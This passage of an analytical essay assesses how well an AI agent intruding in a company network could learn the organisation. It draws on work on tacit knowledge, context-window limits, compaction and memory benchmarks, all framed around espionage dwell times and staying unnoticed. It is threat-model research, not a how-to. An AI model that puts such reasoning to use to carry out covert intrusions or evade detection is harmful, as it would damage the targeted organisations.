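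Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay. Crystals vary, and the one the Russian left in Glasgow after his first visit turned out to be worse than he had told them. But the case shows that an expert can unintentionally leave out something important, and Collins describes several ways this happens. The expert may not realise that the other person needs to be told something, and the other person may not know what to ask. Some things are easy to demonstrate but hard to describe. The expert may also have a useful habit without knowing that it matters. An operator writing notes on a network could have all of these problems. For instance, she might always look at a certain server first but never record this because she no longer notices the habit.

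Collins's later article *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is unstated "for no deep reason". People are keeping it secret or haven't thought to mention it, and they can put it into words a bit at a time. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and hardly matters to someone working at a keyboard. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. In Collins's example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but someone still has to judge how much the finished product can acceptably vary.

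Much of the knowledge missing from an operator's notes is probably relational, so more careful notes would capture more of it. Collective knowledge is harder to write down. An intruder who imitates a company's staff needs a sense of which requests would seem odd there, and the staff themselves may be unable to explain what makes a request odd. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that share knowledge within an organisation, argues that an AI system's memory can begin to approximate only relational knowledge and is inherently unable to capture collective knowledge.

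"Inherently" goes too far, because Collins himself claims only that, as far as we can foresee, nobody can put collective knowledge into words. In 2001 he gave speaking one's native language as an example of an ability that people can pass on only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, yet language models now write fluently. They learned to do so through training on an enormous amount of text, which changed their weights, so it doesn't follow that a model could pick up one company's unwritten norms from whatever fits in its context window.

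The comparison with notes also depends on who reads them. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026), a paper on how people share their expertise with AI systems, draws on earlier research into the reuse of written knowledge, which found that people who look up their own team's work need less explanation than people seeking expertise they lack. If the newcomer were less skilled than the veteran, some of the gap that remained after reading the notes would come from failing to understand them, not from tacit knowledge.

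### Knowledge that depends on events

Some knowledge about an organisation is readable, meaning that an intruder with the right access can get it at any time, as with server names, network diagrams, manuals and old emails. Other knowledge is event-bound, meaning that it appears only when something happens. An intruder may not learn who approves payments in the finance director's absence until the director goes on holiday, or which controls the accounts department skips under pressure until it closes the books at month end.

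Faster reading could help an agent enormously, but only with knowledge that staff have written down. Albanie argues that models take in context much faster than people do, and that agents have lacked the chat threads, emails and plans from which employees learn. Once agents have that material, he expects them to gain most of the benefit that people get from settling in to a project. This seems right for written knowledge, but an intruding agent would first have to reach the material, and going through a whole company's files in an afternoon might attract attention.

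An intruder can gain event-bound knowledge only by being in the network when the event happens. One who arrives on a random date and stays for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, has a slightly less than even chance of seeing a given monthly event. In 122 days, the median for espionage, the intruder would see about four month-ends but have only a one-in-three chance of seeing the annual accounts. An intruder must stay a full year to be sure of seeing every yearly event. These odds are the same for a person and an AI agent, and running a hundred copies of the agent doesn't improve them.

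An intruder can get some event-bound knowledge from records. If a company keeps a year of emails and login records, an agent can study twelve month-ends without waiting for one. How useful this is depends on what the records contain. Carbanak's screen recordings, for example, could show how a bank made a transfer only if a clerk was making one at the time. Records also can't show how a security team will respond to this particular intruder. Scattered Spider joined defenders' incident calls, but those calls took place only because the defenders had already noticed something.

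## Keeping the target in the context window

An agent that gains access to a company's emails, manuals and login records still has to get their contents to the model. The simplest method is to put the text into the context window and leave it there. Everything the agent has read is then available at every later step, without training or searching. How well the agent can get to know the target this way depends on how much of the organisation's text fits in the window, and on how well the model uses a window that is nearly full.

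### How earlier text changes later predictions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector in a series of layers. After the last layer, it uses the latest token's vector to predict the next token. Inside the layers, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. Without this step, earlier text would not affect the prediction.

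For each token, the model calculates three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores every token so far by how well its key matches the current token's query. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share of a token with score s is e^s divided by the total of e^s over all these tokens, so a slightly higher score brings a much larger share. The model mixes the tokens' values in these proportions and uses the mixture to revise the current token's vector.

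Training fixes the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but the attention shares depend on the text, so new text can change what the model does. In *Position*, a paper on memory for AI agents, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) describe in-context learning as attention changing each layer's output based on earlier examples and experiences.

The simplest form of learning from context is copying. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that some parts of a model find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If the agent's log says that Danube holds live customer data, the next mention of Danube makes "live" more likely.

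Copying isn't enough to apply a naming rule to a new machine, Vistula, because its name hasn't appeared before. But the word appeared many times in the training data, and the model's vector for it has a lot in common with those for Danube and Tagus, since all three are rivers. Vistula's query can therefore match the entries for those two servers better than the entries for Como and Garda, which are lakes, so the model mostly uses the log's information about the servers named after rivers. In a real model, this process is spread over many layers and is much less orderly.

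The rule works after so few examples because the model already knew what a river was. The context only had to show that river names matter at this company. If the company had named its servers after its first forty customers, the model could not tell from four examples whether the next surname belonged on the list. It would need the whole list, which would take up room in the context window.

### Learning from context and from fine-tuning

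Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new text, which puts facts into the weights instead of the context window. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context window or through fine-tuning.

In one test, the model learned facts about fictional celebrities in one direction, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. It then had to choose the matching name from four options, given only the description. It was almost always right when the facts were in context, but after fine-tuning on them it did worse than guessing and was almost always wrong, because it kept choosing names that had appeared as answers in its training. An agent in an unfamiliar network often has to reverse facts like this.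 It may read that Danube runs the payroll, and a week later need to know which machine runs the payroll.

The advantage of context over fine-tuning was large for simple logical deductions and smaller for reversals with nonsense words. Another test used facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all renamed with invented words. Context did better overall on this test, but it hardly helped when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on this test's reversals, probably because the model could also work out the answer from related facts.

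Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and their nonsense words may have made the tasks harder. They also improved fine-tuning considerably by having a model read the facts in context and write out rephrasings and consequences, which they added to the training text. In many cases the fine-tuned model then did better than the one with the facts in context. The study is good evidence that plain fine-tuning on a few facts is a poor way to learn a network, but weaker evidence about what a model can store in its weights when the training text is well prepared.

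Researchers have since tended to treat the methods as complementary. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that context suits rapid learning from a few examples, but that a model with fixed weights can't adapt to fundamental changes in its environment. Chan, one of Lampinen's co-authors, presented tests in the talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* of whether learning in context can also protect old abilities during weight updates by helping to direct each update to the right place.

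The 2025 study's tests with long contexts are relevant to intrusions. When Lampinen and colleagues tested the largest sets of facts in context, they used only an eighth of the documents. This left out little information because the documents overlapped, but they also found that facts interfered with one another as the context grew.

### How much of a firm fits

Suppose an agent has permission to test the security of a firm with 2,000 staff and can read everything there. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 100 tokens is about 60 to 80 English words, enough for a short inventory entry giving a machine's name, owner, location and purpose. This entry size and the others below are reasonable assumptions.

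| Material | Assumption | Tokens | Million-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device inventory | 3,000 devices at 100 tokens | 300,000 | 0.3 |
| Internal wiki | 5,000 pages at 800 tokens | 4 million | 4 |
| One day's mail | 2,000 people, 40 messages each at 250 tokens | 20 million | 20 |
| One day's mail for 12 administrators | 40 messages each at 250 tokens | 120,000 | 0.12 |
| All mail over 122 days | 87 working days | 1.74 billion | 1,740 |

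Most leading models in late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million for that model and two cheaper ones. EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026) reports the same figure for the newer Fable 5.2, based on a cloud provider's catalogue. AI Toolbox puts Google's Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reports a million for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

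A few windows are larger. Meta advertised 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model from April 2025. Subquadratic, a smaller company, released Savant on 2 December with a window of four million tokens (*Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, 2026). It had announced a research result at 12 million tokens in May.

The inventory therefore fits easily into any of these windows. The wiki would fill Savant's window, leaving no room for instructions or the agent's own work. Scout's window would hold the wiki, but only half of one day's mail. A million-token window would hold about 24 minutes of mail from an eight-hour day. This estimate of the mail is probably too high, since it counts a message to ten colleagues ten times, but even a tenth of it would fill two million-token windows a day.

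No human operator reads all of that either. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, a person reads 120,000 words, or roughly 150,000 to 200,000 tokens. Over the 87 working days of a median espionage case, that is 13 to 17 million tokens, less than the firm's mail for a single day. An agent with a million-token window can hold about a week of this reading at once and take it in far faster than a person, but it can't hold all the reading from the whole case.

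Like a person, the agent has to choose what to read. Twelve administrators' mail for a day is only 120,000 tokens, so the agent could keep a week of it in the window alongside part of the inventory. But it first has to know which twelve people to choose, and that already takes some familiarity with the target.

### The cost of rereading

The model processes the whole context at every step, so the agent's user pays for the same text repeatedly. Oz points out in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of a session's length, because doubling the number of steps also doubles the average amount of text processed at each step.

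Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the results of processing text that hasn't changed since the last step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for new text and $0.20 per million for cached text. Rereading a full million-token window therefore costs $0.20 a step, or $200 for a thousand steps, compared with $8,000 without caching.

A window that starts empty costs less. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent fills the window after a thousand steps. By then it has reread about 500 million tokens, which costs about $100, plus the cost of its own output.

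The price of rereading context depends heavily on the provider, and it is falling. OpenAI charges $1 per million cached tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for requests above 272,000 tokens, so rereading a million tokens costs $2. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut its price for rereading by 75% in September, and the Fable 5.2 price is lower still.

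Cost and speed are weaker limits on this approach than the size of the window and how accurately the model uses it. A few hundred dollars, or even a few thousand, would hardly matter to a group that plans to spend months inside a central bank. Delay could matter more, but it would still be small in an intrusion lasting 122 days. Subquadratic reports that Savant takes about 10 seconds to begin answering with a million tokens of context and 45 seconds with four million. At 45 seconds a step, a thousand steps would include twelve and a half hours of waiting.

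### Accuracy as the window fills

One reason a model might use a long context less well is that it has to pick the relevant text out of more text as the context grows. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score of 10 and every other token scores 0. Among a thousand others, the relevant token gets about 96% of the attention. Among a million, it gets about 2% with the same score. Real models are less vulnerable to this because they make many such comparisons and training can teach them to score relevant text much higher. Savant also uses what its makers call sparse attention, in which a token draws on only part of the text.

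*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, evaluated 26 models on a range of tasks at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. A model's average score over lengths up to a million tokens was, on average, 24% lower than its average score over lengths up to 128,000. The drop ranged from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

The stretch from 512,000 to a million tokens makes up about half of the longer average, so that average is weighted towards the hardest lengths. But tasks whose length doesn't vary make up a third of the formula for the overall score, which makes the fall look smaller. Huang and colleagues also cut the middle out of any text too long for a model's window, so some of the fall is due to missing text rather than poor reading.

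Scores fell much more on some tasks than on others. One task showed the model many labelled examples and asked it to label a new one, which is in-context learning much like learning the naming rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 out of 100 on this task over the full range of lengths, but its score for finding and connecting eight related items scattered through a long text fell from 85 to 50. GPT-5.2 also scored 98 on the labelling task, but its score fell from 88 to 47 for finding and connecting the items, and from 75 to 31 for identifying the passages needed to answer a question.

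This suggests that an agent in a large network would learn patterns from a crowded context window more reliably than it would find specific facts. It could learn from hundreds of thousands of tokens how the firm names its machines or words its requests, and still miss the one message that explains where the invoices went. Some weaker models failed to learn even the patterns, as scores on the labelling task varied widely across the 26 models.

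Google Cloud's own *Long context* is much more favourable, reporting that Gemini retrieves information from its million-token window with more than 99% accuracy. The two figures probably come from tests of different difficulty, because one conspicuous fact is far easier to find than eight that resemble or refer to one another. Company networks are full of near-duplicates, such as old and new versions of the same document, so the harder test is a better guide to how a model would perform there.

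Models are improving quickly, however, as the scores of successive versions show.

| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 52 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77 | 71 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74 | 58 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 68 | 9% |

Some of this improvement may come from larger context windows rather than better reading. But Huang and colleagues published in May 2026, before GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Fable models, so the average fall of 24% probably overstates the drop for the best agents now.

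Newer tests still show the problem. *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested Jev, a model built to choose between fixed options, alongside two general models. Jev's accuracy was 93.5% on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% on texts of around 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of a large context window. The longer texts may have come with harder questions, but that would less easily explain why all three models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. An agent's log begins with its instructions and ends with its newest findings, so most of what it has learned about the target is in the middle.

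Extending a model's context window may also weaken the model in other ways. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared shorter- and longer-window versions of open models from two families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The longer-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. These models are small compared with the leading ones, whose developers may have found ways to avoid the loss.

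### Combining scattered facts

Much of what an intruder wants to know is spread across several documents. For example, forty tickets and a staff rota would show that the night-shift administrator handles most account requests at the end of the quarter, even though nobody has written that down. To reach that conclusion from the context window, a model has to find all the pieces and combine them.

Combining facts from a whole wiki is harder for models than finding one fact. The standard test of long contexts, RULER, consists mostly of simpler searches, and *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes it as largely solved by leading models. Savant's score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens is impressive for that length, but it doesn't establish that the model could combine facts in this way. Leading models have not solved a newer test called OOLONG, which joins many small items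 into one document and asks questions about the collection, such as how often each kind occurs. As the documents grow, they can contain more items than a single model can track.

The difficulty of the question can matter as much as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested leading models on texts of 128,000 tokens, and in some tasks up to 365,000, all of which would fit easily into a million-token window. The best models do well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance "uniformly crashes" when the questions are made harder in various ways.

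An agent can work around this in ways that a model on its own can't. If the facts are in a table, it can write a short program to count them. It can also divide a long document among several copies of the model and combine their answers, as the system in *Trained Agentic Context Management* does. But dividing a document can hide patterns that are spread across it. When asked for the most common words in a long document, that system passed on incomplete results from each part, and it did worse as filler text spread the common words more thinly. Similarly, a habit that shows up once in each of forty parts may look unremarkable in each.

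### What compaction drops

An agent that reads a million tokens a day will fill its window daily. Compaction then replaces the contents with a summary of perhaps 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the original. Much of the other 99% is repetition, failed attempts and output nobody will need again, so the agent can often continue without trouble. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Le Fil IA's *Des chercheurs de Nvidia jugent que les très grandes fenêtres de contexte* (2026) reports that Nvidia researchers found regular summaries and keyword searches generally matched the results of keeping the full context, at a fraction of the cost.

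Average results like these may not show the loss of a detail that is needed only once. Dorovatas and colleagues warn that heavy compression of an agent's memories "risks discarding critical information", and the model writing a summary has to select what to keep before it is clear what the agent will need.

Suppose the firm of 2,000 follows the same river-and-lake naming rule. On the third day, the agent reads in a maintenance message that Oder is under repair and that a copy of the invoice archive is on Garda until further notice. The agent is studying staff accounts at the time, not invoices. In that evening's summary, servers named after rivers are listed as live and those named after lakes as holding dummy data. The summary is good and almost entirely true, but it omits the temporary exception for Oder and Garda.

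In the third week, the firm asks whether an outsider could reach its invoices. The agent checks the river servers, skips the lake servers because of its own rule, and reports that the invoices are safe. The rule is misleading because compaction dropped its exception. Without a summary, an agent might have looked at Garda. An intruder's agent with the same summary would also miss the archive, or would search one machine after another and be more likely to attract attention.

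A detail that gets into the first summary can still be dropped from a later one. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 23% chance of surviving fourteen. In practice, the first compaction is probably the riskiest, because the detail is then one line among a million tokens, whereas afterwards it is already in a short list of things worth keeping.

A human operator might forget the maintenance message too. But seeing the name Garda three weeks later could remind her that something about it was unusual, even if she couldn't have recalled the message unprompted. After compaction, the model's context no longer contains anything about Garda that it could connect to the name. A longer summary would save more exceptions, but with 3,000 devices and 5,000 wiki pages, there are too many small oddities to keep them all. The message itself may still be in the firm's mail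 or the agent's saved files, but the agent would need a reason to look for it.

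## Notes and retrieval memory

The maintenance message about Garda would survive any number of compactions if the agent had saved it to a file. Disk space is cheap, so an agent can keep a copy of everything it reads over several months. But a saved copy helps only if the relevant part is back in the context window when the agent needs it.

Developers often have an agent save short notes, which go into the context window at the start of every session, and longer files, which stay on disk until the agent opens them. The LessWrong essay *When Memories Get Good* describes this arrangement, which its author already uses for software projects. An agent testing the firm of 2,000 might keep the river-and-lake rule in its short notes, along with where to find its full description of each server.

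### How a note gets lost

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) compares twelve memory systems and divides their work into extraction (deciding what to write down), storage, retrieval (finding it again) and maintenance (revising it when the facts change). At any of these steps, an agent could lose the message about Garda, which holds a copy of the invoice archive while Oder is under repair.

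A detail about invoices may never make it into an agent's notes, because the agent has no reason yet to expect a question about them. According to *When Memories Get Good*, a model writing notes has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and which parts of that will be useful in future sessions. To do this, it has to distinguish what it learned in training from what it has just read, and predict how a later copy will react to the note. A model can also give a note too much weight. The essay also reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treats notes at the start of its context window as important even when they have nothing to do with the task.

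If the agent does write a note, it can store the whole message, a one-line summary, or an updated rule such as "lakes are for testing, except Garda". The rule is quick to read, but it doesn't show that the exception was temporary or what caused it. If the agent later tidies its notes, it may drop the exception, just as compaction can.

Repeatedly rewriting notes makes them measurably worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that kept rewriting their notes as they gained experience. They grouped experiences that didn't belong together and drew lessons that were too broad, and each rewrite built on the errors of the one before. In the clearest case, an agent became worse at the same problems it had based its notes on. In one set of tests, the standard way of rewriting gave 43.2% accuracy, and none of the variations did as well as keeping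 the raw records. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, reports that the benefit of such notes rises at first and then falls until the agent would do better with no notes.

Next, the agent has to find the note. A simple search looks for entries that share words with the query, so a search for "invoices" would miss a note about the "billing archive". A search by meaning avoids this problem. A second model turns the query and every stored entry into vectors, and the system returns the entries whose vectors are most similar to the query's, usually a fixed number such as ten. If the firm's files contain two hundred entries about invoices, the one about Garda may rank fortieth and not be returned.

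A search that returns a fixed number of results also works poorly when knowledge is spread across many entries, such as the forty tickets and the rota that reveal an administrator's habits. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) point out in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* that such a search may miss what the model needs. An agent that reads the results and adjusts its query over several searches can handle vague or multi-step questions better, but it still can't search for a pattern it has no reason to suspect.

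Entries can also be related to the task without helping. In *Memory as Belief* (2026), some memory methods did worse than having no memory, probably because they picked entries for their similarity to the task rather than their usefulness. Peng, Li and colleagues found something similar in AI systems for authorised security testing (*Hackers or Hallucinators?*, 2026). When they removed the reference library from each of six systems, three did significantly better, with one going from 42 to 57 points and another from 83 to 90. The libraries had returned material that didn't match the target, which misled the agents. Those libraries held general security knowledge, so this is only indirect evidence about notes on a single network, which are more likely to be relevant but can go out of date.

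The note about Garda goes out of date as soon as the firm repairs Oder and deletes the copy. To correct it, the agent has to notice the change, find every entry that relied on the old fact, and rewrite each one. Hu and colleagues test this ability with histories of up to 262,000 tokens in which later statements contradict earlier ones. Some questions can be answered with a single updated fact, and others require the agent to combine several. No method they tried was good at all four of updating facts, finding facts, learning from examples and understanding long texts.

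Some developers have built memory systems specifically to track facts that change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) presents one that beat the other memory systems on a new test of up to about 600 conversational turns. On an older, more general test, one model scored 65.6% with this system and 66.6% with the whole history in its context window. So even a good memory system may do no better than having the whole history in context, when the history is short enough to fit.

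### How long the notes would fit

*When Memories Get Good* includes a rough estimate of how long an agent could keep adding notes that always stay in its context window. If the window holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it, 500,000 tokens are left for notes. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens of new notes per task and does ten tasks a day would fill that space in 50 days.

The author made these numbers up to show how much room there is. The estimate assumes that the agent never shortens, merges or deletes a note, has to keep every note in the context window all the time, and keeps learning new things at the same rate. The author considers this close to a worst case, because most notes could just point to a file on disk. At 1,000 tokens a day, the notes would fit for 500 days. A newer model with a larger window might also come out in the meantime, and it could read the old notes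 and compress them.

Fifty days is well short of the 122-day median for espionage. To last 122 days, the agent could write at most about 4,100 tokens of permanent notes a day, or roughly 2,500 to 3,300 words. For the 393-day average of the BRICKSTORM cases, the limit would be about 1,270 tokens, or 760 to 1,020 words. Either limit allows a detailed daily report, so an agent probably wouldn't have to stop taking notes for lack of space.

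The estimate doesn't account for how useful the notes would be. If a task uses 500,000 tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of notes, the agent keeps one token in 500, so the notes' usefulness depends on how well it chose what to keep. Half a million tokens of notes would also fill half the context window before any work begins, and models become less accurate as their windows fill. An experiment is needed to measure how much an agent benefits from its notes.

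### Learning an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to learning an unfamiliar network. It gave AI systems six series of related problems, on databases, software bugs, radio signals, patient survival, furniture sales and poker. Each series had a hidden structure that a system could discover along the way and use later.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews, such as how many verified purchases the electronics category has. The database has ten tables covering three product categories. The agent gets no description of the database and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question.

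Asawa and colleagues made the database confusing in ways that real databases often are. They gave the columns obscure abbreviations and numbered the product categories, so an agent has to work out that the electronics reviews are in the table for group 2. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two categories. One category has no table of product attributes. Some columns are misleading, including an outdated average rating that covers only 30% of office products.

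They changed the database after question 20. Electronics got a new price column, but the old one stayed, with outdated prices. For musical instruments, the review dates moved into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappeared. An agent that trusts what it learned earlier may keep querying the wrong column without getting an error.

This is much like learning the naming and layout of a company's network, and the migration is a small example of drift, a change that makes earlier knowledge wrong. An agent inside a network would have a harder time in some ways. In the database task, there are no staff who might notice an odd query, and a mistake affects only the agent's score on one question. The agents also found out when their answers were wrong, which an intruder often wouldn't.

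### Working out the gain

The reward for a correct answer is 1 minus the fraction of the 15 allowed queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer gets 0. A strong model could score well by exploring the database efficiently for each question, without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each question. The gain is the reward with experience minus the reward without it.

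Suppose an agent needs nine queries for a question when it starts fresh and three when it has experience. Its rewards are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gain is 0.4. An agent that already earned 0.9 when starting fresh could gain 0.1 at most, however well it learned. To allow for this, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

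In the example, this is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, achieved the best real result on the database task when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It earned 22.05 points out of 40 with experience and 8.20 without, a normalised gain of (22.05 − 8.20) ÷ (40 − 8.20), or 43.6%.

Even an agent that knew the whole layout couldn't reach 100%, because the maximum assumes correct answers with no queries, and the agent would usually need one query to look up each answer. With one query per question, it would earn 37.3 points, and Claude Code's normalised gain would have been about 92%. Claude Code therefore got nearly half of the benefit realistically available.

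### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and memory method. The simplest method, plain context, keeps the full history in the context window. Others rely on a notepad that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 picks out memories automatically and retrieves the ten that seem most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's similar harness, keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary. The table shows the normalised gain for the eight combinations that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

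| Model | Method | All six tasks | Database task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain context | 25.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain context | 20.1% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 19% |

Plain context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall gain, and most of the dedicated memory systems did worse than plain context with the same model. ACE was the most expensive, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for plain context with GPT-5.4.

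But Asawa and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory. Mem0 matched plain context across the six tasks and did much better on the database task. Several systems have margins of error above five percentage points, so the difference between first and second place could be due to chance. Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, has slightly different figures, with plain context and Claude Code tied at 24.1% and Mem0 ahead of plain context on GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues also ran each system's fresh-start comparison only once per task, so the published margins of error don't account for chance variation in those runs.

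The results show more clearly how much notes can hurt performance. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's basic bet) over 120 hands when it had no memory of earlier hands. It won only 115 with its notepad, and 340 with the full history in context. The opponents followed fixed strategies that a player could have worked out, so more experience should have helped.

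Bug fixing is the task most like METR's comparison of software maintainers with outside contractors, in which the maintainers were about ten times as fast. Agents fixed nine bugs in one project and then ten in another, and scored higher for using fewer steps. Plain context with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of about 23%, and four of the twelve systems did worse with experience than without. This suggests that agents don't become familiar with a project quickly. It doesn't show that they couldn't become as familiar with one as METR's maintainers were, because the maintainers had far more experience than nine or ten bugs.

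Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early false beliefs even after learning that their answers were wrong. Other agents overreacted to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York and submitted a flat forecast of about 230 a year. Its score barely changed, and in the next round it decided it had underestimated them and submitted a forecast that rose from 321 to 580 over five years. Neither forecast gave much weight to the longer record of sales.

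An agent can also have the right notes and fail to use them. In the patient survival task, each study measured only some of the relevant traits, so agents had to fill the gaps from earlier studies. One agent had seen how three earlier studies recorded their data, but at study 15 it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups came from some other study and didn't apply. It submitted the same estimate for all 28 and earned almost nothing.

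These results are only a limited guide to long intrusions. Most of the series contain tens of problems, closer to a few days of work than several months. Plain context works well when the history fits in the context window, but the history of a 122-day intrusion wouldn't fit. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that updates a model's weights, so the results don't show whether one would have learned more. The developers of the models they tested have since replaced them with better ones, and the leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems. There are also no human scores to compare the agents with yet, though Snorkel AI is working on them for some of the tasks.

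### Why a completion rate is not a gain

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger and newer test that uses ordinary professional work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later assignments draw on earlier ones. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chips use an old processor design. It first lists which later fixes affect the chips, then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security, and writes a notice of known faults for customers.

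The models' weights stay fixed, but the harness can carry notes and skills from one level to the next and from one ladder to another. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 ladders when it received feedback after a failed first attempt and could try again. With a single attempt per level, it cleared 42.2%.

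These figures measure how much of the work the system could do, not how much it learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing any level it reached would pass the first level of 75% of the ladders, the second level of 56%, and the fifth level of 24%. Overall, it would clear 46% of the levels, which is close to the best system's result. The real levels differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that Claude Code learned nothing. But an agent with no memory could achieve a completion rate near 48% if it were good enough at the individual assignments.

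The median system's pass rate fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth. This decline does not show a failure to learn, because an agent that fails one level automatically fails the levels above it, and the later assignments also have longer checklists. The exam's makers say that to measure the gain from what an agent carries between ladders, they would need a matched run in which the harness returns to its starting state before each ladder, and they have not reported one.

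Exam scores depended a lot on the harness. Six models ran in two open harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and all six did better in Hermes-Agent. With feedback, they cleared an average of 28.2% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Again, some of that difference may be unrelated to memory.

### When the history is too long

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that span several sessions, where later sessions depend on earlier ones. An agent might buy a camera in one session and need a compatible lens in the next, or plan a trip for a group whose members join one at a time and want to share certain meals. The paper compares agents that had their full history in context with agents that used retrieval or a dedicated memory system. The table shows some of the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

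| Method | Web searches solved | Shopping tasks solved | Travel requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 6% | 13% | 89% |
| Retrieval by meaning | 27% | 4% | 42% |
| MemoRAG, retrieval from condensed records | 35% | 1% | 47% |
| Letta, a memory system | 23% | 0% | 15% |
| Mem0 with links between entries | 21% | 0% | 12% |

Retrieval worked much better than the full history for web searches, where a single session could run to more than 120,000 tokens. He and colleagues think so much text overwhelmed the model and kept its early mistakes in context. In the travel task, the history was shorter and the agent needed exact details, such as which restaurant another traveller had chosen for the second evening. The full history worked far better for this task than any form of retrieval, and the systems that condensed it did worst.

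An intruding agent would have both problems. Its history would be long enough to require retrieval, and its next step might depend on an exact server name or the wording of one email. The results favour keeping the original records and searching them over summarising everything. Retrieval also held up better than heavily condensed memory when He and colleagues tested tasks that required precise reuse of earlier information.

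No method completed a single travel plan without a mistake, even though the agent with the full history met 89% of the requirements. The two results are consistent because an agent with an 89% chance of getting each of 30 independent details right will get them all right only about 3% of the time. Staying unnoticed in a network is similar, since one wrong detail can give the intruder away.

Every method did worse as the chain of dependent sessions grew longer. He and colleagues suggest this is partly because nobody had trained the agents to use these memory systems. *When Memories Get Good* proposes a way to do that. One copy of the model would finish a task and write notes, and other copies would use those notes to attempt both similar and unrelated tasks. The training would reward good overall results and penalise long notes. The author hasn't tried it, but it wouldn't require a new kind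 of model.

The results also depend on the strength of the model. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports a rerun of two parts of MemoryArena with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Every memory method met between 2.6% and 4% of the travel requirements, too narrow a range to show which methods were better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is much stronger but is no longer a leading model, and newer models would probably do better than the table suggests.

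### Hidden rules and human players

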